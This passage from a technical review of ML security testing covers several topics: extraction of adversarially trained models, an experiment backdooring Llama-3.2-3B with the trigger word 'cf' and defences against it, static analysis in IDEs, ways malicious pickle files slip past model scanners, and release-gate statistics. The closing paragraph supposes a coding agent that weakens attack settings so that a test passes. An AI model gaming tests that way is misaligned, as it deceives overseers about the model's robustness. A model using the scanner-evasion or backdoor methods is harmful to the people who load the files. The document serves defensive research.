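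*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) offers a more direct test, because its normal and adversarially trained models had almost the same accuracy, between 96.1% and 96.5%, in classifying photographs of house numbers. With 15,000 queries, a copy of the normal model had a fidelity of 57.5%, and copies of the eight adversarially trained models had between 59.7% and 65.8%. With 50,000 queries, the gap almost closed, with 84.8% for the normal model and 84.6% to 87.4% for the others. Adversarial training therefore seems to make copying faster, at least in this set-up. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a thief may need fewer queries to map a robust model because it gives the same answer throughout the area around each input.

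However, Khaled and colleagues apparently generated their adversarial examples once, before retraining, instead of making new ones at every step. That is a weaker defence than standard adversarial training, and it may be why accuracy stayed so high.

Amulet's evidence that the defence increases the risk is also weaker than the table suggests, because the experiment includes no fidelity figures for undefended models. The outlier experiment's figures for undefended models can serve as a rough baseline: 99.1% on Census, 94.6% on LFW, 92.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 86.5% on CIFAR-10. Compared with these, adversarial training clearly raised fidelity only on Fashion-MNIST and, at the largest budget, on LFW, and it lowered fidelity on Census.

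Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training exposes hidden attributes, but could not reach a conclusion. On Census, the attack's balanced accuracy rose by only about two percentage points for both race and sex. On LFW, it rose from 67% to 72% for race before falling again, but those models were barely robust.

### Private training and a hidden trigger

Waheed and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They trained it to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. An attacker poisoned some of the 67,349 training sentences by inserting the meaningless word "cf" and changing their labels to one the attacker chose. If this backdoor works, the model gives that label to any sentence containing "cf".

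ONION, a defence designed for this attack, uses another language model to find and delete words that don't fit their context. It cut the backdoor's success rate to about 8% or less, regardless of how many sentences the attacker had poisoned. A trigger that reads naturally would be a harder test.

Differentially private training, which is meant to protect the people in the training data, also weakened the backdoor. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

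| Poisoned sentences | Normal training | Privacy epsilon of 8 | Privacy epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training would appear to stop backdoors if a developer tried only 67 poisoned sentences, but to have no effect if the developer tried only 3,367. It also lowers accuracy, from about 96% with normal training to 94% with an epsilon of 8 and 88% to 90% with an epsilon of 1.

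Private training limits how much each sentence can change the model, so a few poisoned sentences have little effect, but thousands that push in the same direction still add up. Waheed and colleagues link this to the formal guarantee, which weakens as the group of records grows. For a group of k records, the limit e^ε becomes e^(kε), which is about 10²⁹ for 67 records and an epsilon of 1. A limit that large is much too weak to explain the result with 67 sentences. The protection at that level was measured with this training method and this attack, and a different backdoor might get past it.

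### Several defences, several attackers

Amulet cannot yet test two defences together if both act during training, as adversarial training and differential privacy do. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) describes a method called Def\Con that predicts whether defences will conflict. It checks when each one acts and whether a later defence removes something an earlier one needs. For example, some fingerprints are adversarial examples that fool both a model and its copies, so making the model robust to adversarial examples can disable them. Def\Con was right about 27 of 30 new combinations, but that score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them conflicted.

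Attackers can also help each other. For example, one may poison the training data to make another's membership inference more accurate. Tests that treat each attacker separately would miss this.

### Breadth or depth

Waheed and colleagues chose to test many risks, with only one or two widely used attacks for each. This makes it practical to compare many risks before and after a change, but a weak attack makes a risk look smaller than it is.

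Such tests can be badly wrong, as they were in DEEPSEC, one of the 11 libraries in their survey. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of its attacks and one defence, and found a significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC's FGSM fooled a digit classifier 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version fooled the same model 66% of the time. DEEPSEC also prepared its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on defended ones, so every test was a transfer attack. It then averaged the results over attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever worked best.

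Amulet's developers compared their attacks with published results, which should catch many such errors, but one of their evasion results should be rechecked. PGD left the CelebA classifiers with a robust accuracy of 8.6% to 10.1%. For three of the four classifiers, that figure is within 0.1 percentage points of their error rate on unaltered pictures. With two classes, this would happen if the attack pushed every picture away from the model's own answer, making right answers wrong and wrong answers right. If so, the attack fooled the models on almost every picture they had originally got right, and their true robust accuracy is close to zero. This explanation fits the numbers better than the one Waheed and colleagues suspect, which is that the large dataset made the models harder to fool.

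Membership inference results depend just as much on the choice of attack. On Amulet's overfitted model, the AUC was 0.64 with online LiRA and 0.49 with offline LiRA. Melis and colleagues found a similar gap with PrivacyGuard, which offers several membership attacks so that a developer can check one against another.

Running the same attack before and after a change can still mislead, because a defence can disable the attack without reducing the risk. Private training, for instance, can mask a model's gradients, so a test with PGD might suggest that evasion had become harder when it hadn't. An apparent increase in risk can also be misleading, since a stronger attack might have succeeded just as often on the original model. A developer who uses Amulet and finds a change in either direction should therefore repeat the test on both models with the strongest attacks available for that risk.

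## What an IDE could check, and what must run elsewhere

Few developers would run all these tests by hand after every change. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed automating them in two places. Static analysis would check machine-learning code in the IDE, where developers write and debug it, before they submitted it to a shared repository. Attack tests would run in the build pipeline, which automatically tests and releases each submitted change. Engineers could then fix problems without learning "alien processes" outside their normal work.

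The proposal is only a few sentences long. It describes how static analysis works on ordinary software, calls its use against attacks on machine learning "less explored", and suggests combining two existing techniques as a first step.

### How static analysis searches code

A static analyser first turns the code into a syntax tree. Suppose the lender's program contains this line:

`data = numpy.load(path, allow_pickle=True)`

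In the tree, this line becomes an assignment whose two branches are the name `data` and a function call. The call has its own branches for the function's name, the path, and the option with its value. The tree leaves out spacing and comments, so a rule can match any call to `numpy.load` with that option switched on, however the developer laid out the line.

The analyser then builds a control-flow graph, which links each statement to the statements that could run next. An "if" statement has two outgoing links. Suppose the lender wants every request to go through a query counter before it reaches the model. A rule can search the graph for a path from the incoming request to the model that avoids the counter. If the code for returning customers skips the counter, the search finds that path, even though each line looks fine by itself.

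Checking larger programs also requires a call graph, which records which functions call which others. Without one, a rule may miss an unsafe call in a helper function in another file. *SpecDetect4ML* (2025) combines all three structures with a record of how data moves through the program. According to the paper, two earlier checkers for machine-learning code, mlpylint and CodeSmile, only match local patterns in the syntax tree.

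Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested starting from the call-graph tool in *Code2Graph* (Gharibi, Tripathi and Lee, 2018), a prototype that maps Python programs and measures how similar their possible execution paths are. It worked on TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, but it was designed to help people understand and search code, and it has no security checks. According to *PyCG* (2021), which presents a more accurate call-graph tool, Code2graph only displays graphs built by an older program, Pyan, and shares its limits.

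The second technique, symbolic execution, runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs, collects the conditions that lead down each path, and uses a solver to check whether any real input could meet them. In the lender's program, it could show whether a request can skip the query counter. The call graph would show which functions to follow.

### Is the weakness in the code at all?

Static analysis examines code, but a model's weakness to adversarial examples lies in its learned parameters. The lender's two linear models support this. Each multiplies three features by three weights and adds a constant, so the same program can run both, and nothing in it distinguishes them. Both models approve an applicant at (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The smallest L-infinity change that leads to a refusal is 0.167 with the original parameters and 0.029 with the retrained ones.

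An analyser could also load the parameters, then use symbolic execution to treat the three features as unknowns and search for a refusal within the perturbation budget. This would be a form of certification and would have the same difficulty with large networks. Each unit such as max(0, b − 0.5) splits the program into two paths, so a network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰.

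The objection therefore holds for evasion and for what a model has memorised. But people write the code that loads the model, prepares its data, returns results to users and runs the attack tests, and mistakes in that code can make an attack easier or hide a weakness.

| Fault | What a checker could look for | Ready-made check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of model files | Functions that can run code hidden in a file | Yes |
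| Test data leaking into training | Data used in both training and evaluation | Yes |
| Full confidence scores returned to users | Probabilities that reach the reply without rounding | Developer must write one |
| No query limit | A path to the model that skips the counter | Developer must write one |
| Attack with too few steps | Steps × step size smaller than epsilon | Developer must write one |

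### Rules for machine-learning code

Semgrep is a static analysis tool that searches code for patterns. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) describes 11 rules for machine-learning code. Five warn about functions that could run an attacker's code from a file, and one warns about an unsafe way of reading XML. The other five cover bugs and inefficiencies, such as data-loading processes that all apply the same "random" changes to training images.

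Such patterns need care. The rule for `numpy.load` flags `allow_pickle` when its value is True or any positive whole number, because Python treats those numbers as true. A text search for "True" would miss `allow_pickle=1`. Another rule covers four PyTorch functions for sharing data between machines, which use the same unsafe file format even though their names don't indicate it.

Trail of Bits gives no accuracy figures for the rules, and none of the rules addresses evasion, extraction, inversion or membership inference. A developer could add some that do. For example, a rule could multiply the number of PGD steps by the step size and warn if the result is smaller than epsilon, as it was in the flawed test of the diverse networks. This check would not work if the settings came from a separate configuration file that the analyser doesn't read.

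Rules about confidence scores and query limits would raise more false alarms, because many companies round scores or limit queries in a gateway in front of the application, and a check of the application's code doesn't cover the gateway. These rules are better as warnings than as reasons to reject a change.

### Test data that leaks into training

Data leakage here means that test data has influenced training, not that an attacker has extracted private records. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) gives an example with random data, on which any model should be right about half the time. The code picks the most promising features using all the data before separating the training and test sets, and the reported accuracy is 76%.

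To find such mistakes, the paper's analyser follows each dataset through the code and checks whether data used for evaluation also affected training. Three types are common: the same records appear in both the training and test sets, a step such as scaling or feature selection uses all the data before the split, or a developer repeatedly uses one test set to choose between models.

Leakage can also spoil an attack test. Suppose a membership attack finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which implies a privacy epsilon of at least 4.6. If 5% of the supposed non-members were actually in the training data, the attack would flag about 10% of them too. The measured false-positive rate would rise to about 0.6% and the implied epsilon would fall to 2.8, so the model would look safer than it is.

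*LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds this kind of check to Visual Studio Code, a widely used IDE. It works on Jupyter notebooks, which combine short blocks of code with their results. The developer clicks to start the analysis, selects a leak from a table and can have the extension rewrite the notebook to remove it. The extension is close to what Siva Kumar and colleagues imagined, although it finds errors in evaluation rather than attacks.

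### Scanning model files

Many of the unsafe functions above read pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a program whose instructions rebuild the saved object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Ordinary model files use these instructions to rebuild parts of the model. A malicious file can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with the attacker's command, which runs as soon as someone loads the file.

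Safer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of those repositories.

Model-file scanners read these instructions without running them, so they also do static analysis. ModelScan has a list of dangerous functions and flags files that use them. Fickling has a list of safe functions and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. Qin and colleagues tested all three, mostly on files for which Hugging Face had no scan result.

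| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms among harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file, so its warnings carry almost no information here. ModelScan raised few false alarms but could not read three files in ten. All three scanners flagged all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues count these files as harmless.

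Scanners also miss real attacks. In tests for *PickleBall* (2025), ModelScan passed nine malicious models. Five used functions missing from its list, three loaded a second file that was harmful, and one contained several end markers, which made the scanner stop reading too soon. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PickleScan on Hugging Face flagged a malicious file when its name ended in .pkl or .pt, but labelled the same file "not a pickle" when the name ended in .json or .keras.

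A newer kind of attack alters the table that Python uses to look up functions by number, so that a harmless-looking number in a later instruction refers to a dangerous function. PickleScan caught every example of this attack, ModelScan missed them all, and Fickling couldn't scan them.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tracks the effect of each instruction and examines how the file uses what it imports. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it flagged all of the malicious ones and 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers built this benchmark and included attacks they had discovered, so an independent test might be less favourable.

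PickleBall instead blocks any function that the type of model being loaded shouldn't need. It stopped all the malicious models in its tests, but also refused to load 51 of 252 harmless ones. Developers who can choose the file format can avoid the problem by using one that holds only data.

According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, ModelScan's maker, Protect AI, recommends running it in the build pipeline and doing so more than once. Repeated scans make sense because someone could replace a file between download and release. These scans don't test the model's behaviour, so a file that is safe to load may still contain a model with a hidden trigger or no robustness.

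### When each attack test can run

Attack tests need a trained model. While a developer is editing training code, the new model doesn't exist yet, so a test in the IDE can only attack the previous one, unless the model is small enough to retrain in seconds. Attacking the previous model is still useful if the edit affects something around the model, such as a filter or the rounding of inputs.

For larger models, the schedule depends mostly on computing time. Cinà and colleagues published run times for the attacks in AttackBench, measured on a V100, an older data-centre graphics processor. They don't state how many images each time covers, but it is most likely a batch of 128. If so, the times scale to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as follows.

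| Attack on 1,000 images | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| FGSM at one epsilon | 3 seconds |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1.5 minutes |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of five starting points | 7 minutes |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 37 minutes |
| C&W (L-infinity version) | 5 hours |

The C&W run made fewer passes through the model than the longest PGD run but took eight times as long, so the number of passes is a poor guide to how long an attack takes.

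These appear to be times for the slowest of five models. One attack with about 1,000 steps took 292 seconds on one model and 4.3 seconds on another, so developers should time the attacks on their own model before deciding when to run them. The lender's linear model has four parameters, so all these attacks would finish almost instantly on it.

Membership and extraction tests usually take longer because they train new models. Jebreel and colleagues reported seven minutes of training per CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, the seven shadow models for LiRA in Melis and colleagues' demonstration would take 49 minutes, and the three for RMIA would take 21. If the developer's model takes a day to train, seven shadow models would take a week on the same hardware. Extraction tests take a similar amount of time because the tester has to train the copy.

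A reasonable schedule for a mid-sized image classifier might look like this.

| When | Tests |
|---|---|
| While coding | Static checks, FGSM on the previous model, saved adversarial examples |
| For each new model | File scan, PGD from several starting points, Square Attack with a query limit, a membership attack without shadow models |
| Overnight or weekly | C&W or AutoAttack, LiRA or RMIA, extraction with a fixed query limit |
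| Before release | Inversion, with a person comparing the results, and adaptive attacks on any defence |

Rerunning saved adversarial examples is the attack test that takes the least compute. The developer keeps inputs that fooled an earlier model and runs them through the new one in a single pass. Any that still work show that the weakness remains, but if they all fail, the developer has learned little, because this is a transfer attack and a fresh attack on the new model might succeed.

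The second row has "each new model" because a model can change when the code doesn't. Bitton and colleagues point out that production systems often retrain automatically on fresh data. A pipeline that tests only after code changes would miss the retrained models. The systems they describe already check whether a new model outperforms a baseline before release, and attack tests would fit into that step. Changes to the documentation don't need an attack test.

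### How many inputs a gate needs

An automatic test needs a rule for when to block a release, often called a gate. Suppose the lender now uses a large network and blocks any new version whose robust accuracy is at least two percentage points below that of the old one. With n test inputs and a true robust accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured figure is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 inputs and 1.6 points for 1,000. The gate compares two measurements. If each uses its own random sample, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or 7.1 points for 100 inputs per sample.

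A two-point drop could therefore easily occur by chance. If the two versions were equally robust, the gate would still block the new one about 42% of the time with 100 inputs and 19% of the time with 1,000. With 100 inputs, it would also let through about three in ten versions that had become five points less robust.

Testing both versions on the same inputs helps because any input that is unusually easy or hard affects both results. Only the inputs on which the versions differ contribute to the noise. If d is the share of such inputs and the versions are equally robust overall, the standard error of the difference is

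√(d/n).

Suppose the outcome changes for 4% of inputs, half of them in each direction.

| Inputs | Separate samples: standard error | False blocks | Same inputs: standard error | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 42% | 2.0 points | 22% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 19% | 0.6 points | 0.1% |

The two-point gate is workable with 1,000 shared inputs. With 100, it still fails one in five harmless changes, so developers would soon ignore it.

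A better gate for a small test counts the changes in each direction. If nine inputs that withstood the attack on the old version fail on the new one, and two change the other way, that is reasonable evidence that the new version is worse. A fair coin flipped 11 times would land heads nine or more times only about 3% of the time.

Even this shows only that one trained model is worse than another. Retraining the same code with a different random seed would also change robust accuracy slightly. To find out whether a code change caused a drop, the developer would have to train several models with each version of the code.

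Membership tests need even more data, because their most useful results concern rare errors. A false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to one record among 1,000 non-members and ten among 10,000. Even with 10,000, chance alone could easily make the count seven or thirteen.

Language models add another source of noise, because the same prompt can produce a safe reply in one run and a harmful one in the next. *AVISE* cites a study which found that most security tests for language models treat each run in isolation, when they should combine results from many runs. A gate that sends each prompt only once may pass a model one day and fail the same model another day.

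### Why a test set wears out

When developers test every version on the same inputs, they learn a little about the test set each time they see a result. Over many versions, they may end up with a model that works better on those inputs than on new ones. This is the third type of leakage described above, and an automatic gate can cause it even when the code is correct.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large a test set has to be to allow for this. A team writes conditions based on the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy and the share of predictions that changed, and their system calculates how many test inputs each condition needs. For example, the team can require the new model to be at least two points more accurate, or to change fewer than 10% of the old predictions.

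For a single accuracy figure, the basic formula is

N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the allowed error and δ the chance of exceeding it. (This is a third use of the letter epsilon, unrelated to the perturbation budget or to privacy.) An error of one point with a δ of 0.01% takes about 46,000 inputs.

To test 32 versions without showing developers the results, the system divides δ by 32, and N rises to about 63,000. If developers see whether each version passed, they can adapt the next one. There are 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures, so the system divides δ by 2³², and N rises to about 157,000. Allowing an error of five points instead of one reduces N to about 6,300.

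Renggli and colleagues designed the system for ordinary accuracy, but the formula also works for robust accuracy under a fixed attack, because each input still counts as either right or wrong. Most of the work in measuring ordinary accuracy is labelling, and they estimate that two to four engineers could label 30,000 to 60,000 simple examples in a day. For an attack test, computing time matters too. At the speeds estimated above, running 40 steps of PGD on 157,000 images would take almost four hours for each version.

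These are worst-case figures, and for some common conditions the paper's more refined methods need up to 100 times fewer labels. A team can also hide the results from its developers. One of the system's settings accepts every change and emails the outcome to someone outside the development team. This protects the test set but removes the quick feedback that automation was meant to provide. As a compromise, the team can show developers the results on one set of inputs and keep a second set for occasional checks. When repeated use makes the first set unreliable for testing, the team can use it for development and replace it.

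### What developers can use in late 2026

The parts of the 2020 proposal that exist are mostly separate tools. LeakageDetector can check for leaked test data in the IDE, and Semgrep's rules can run there or in the build pipeline. No well-known IDE extension runs extraction or inversion tests, although a less prominent one may exist. Developers still have to write their own scripts for those tests around a library such as ART.

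Those scripts depend on software that often goes unmaintained. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, studied 28 robustness tools on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, only five had received a code change in the previous 180 days. Another 22, including cleverhans, had not, and the owner of the remaining tool had archived it. The estimated median time before a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years. ART, which had a code change in December 2025, meets the study's definition of active.

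Pinning the version of every package in the pipeline keeps a new release of PyTorch from breaking an inactive tool. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version and its software environment along with the results.

Earlier research suggests that an extension would also need static analysis inside the IDE, quick fixes and rules developers can edit. Developers asked for these in studies cited by *Closing the Gap* (2024), which describes a Visual Studio Code extension that finds security flaws in ordinary code. An extension could offer a quick fix for a leaked test set by rewriting a few lines, but not for a drop in robust accuracy, which may take days of retraining to remedy. An IDE would probably help most by showing the inputs that newly fail, with the attack and settings that caused each failure.

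Effort is another obstacle. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) reports a survey about a proposed set of robustness checks. One participant worried about the work of implementing them for each model. Others wanted more detail about detected attacks, such as how severe they were and which part of an image they had altered.

AI agents could take over some of this work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents an agent that chooses and runs attacks on classifiers or language models from a plain-language request, though its case study covers only a language model. A coding agent that can run commands can also call Semgrep, ModelScan or an ART script after each edit. But an agent told to make a test pass might weaken the attack instead of improving the model, for example by reducing the number of steps. The team should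 keep the attack settings and test inputs where the agent can't change them.
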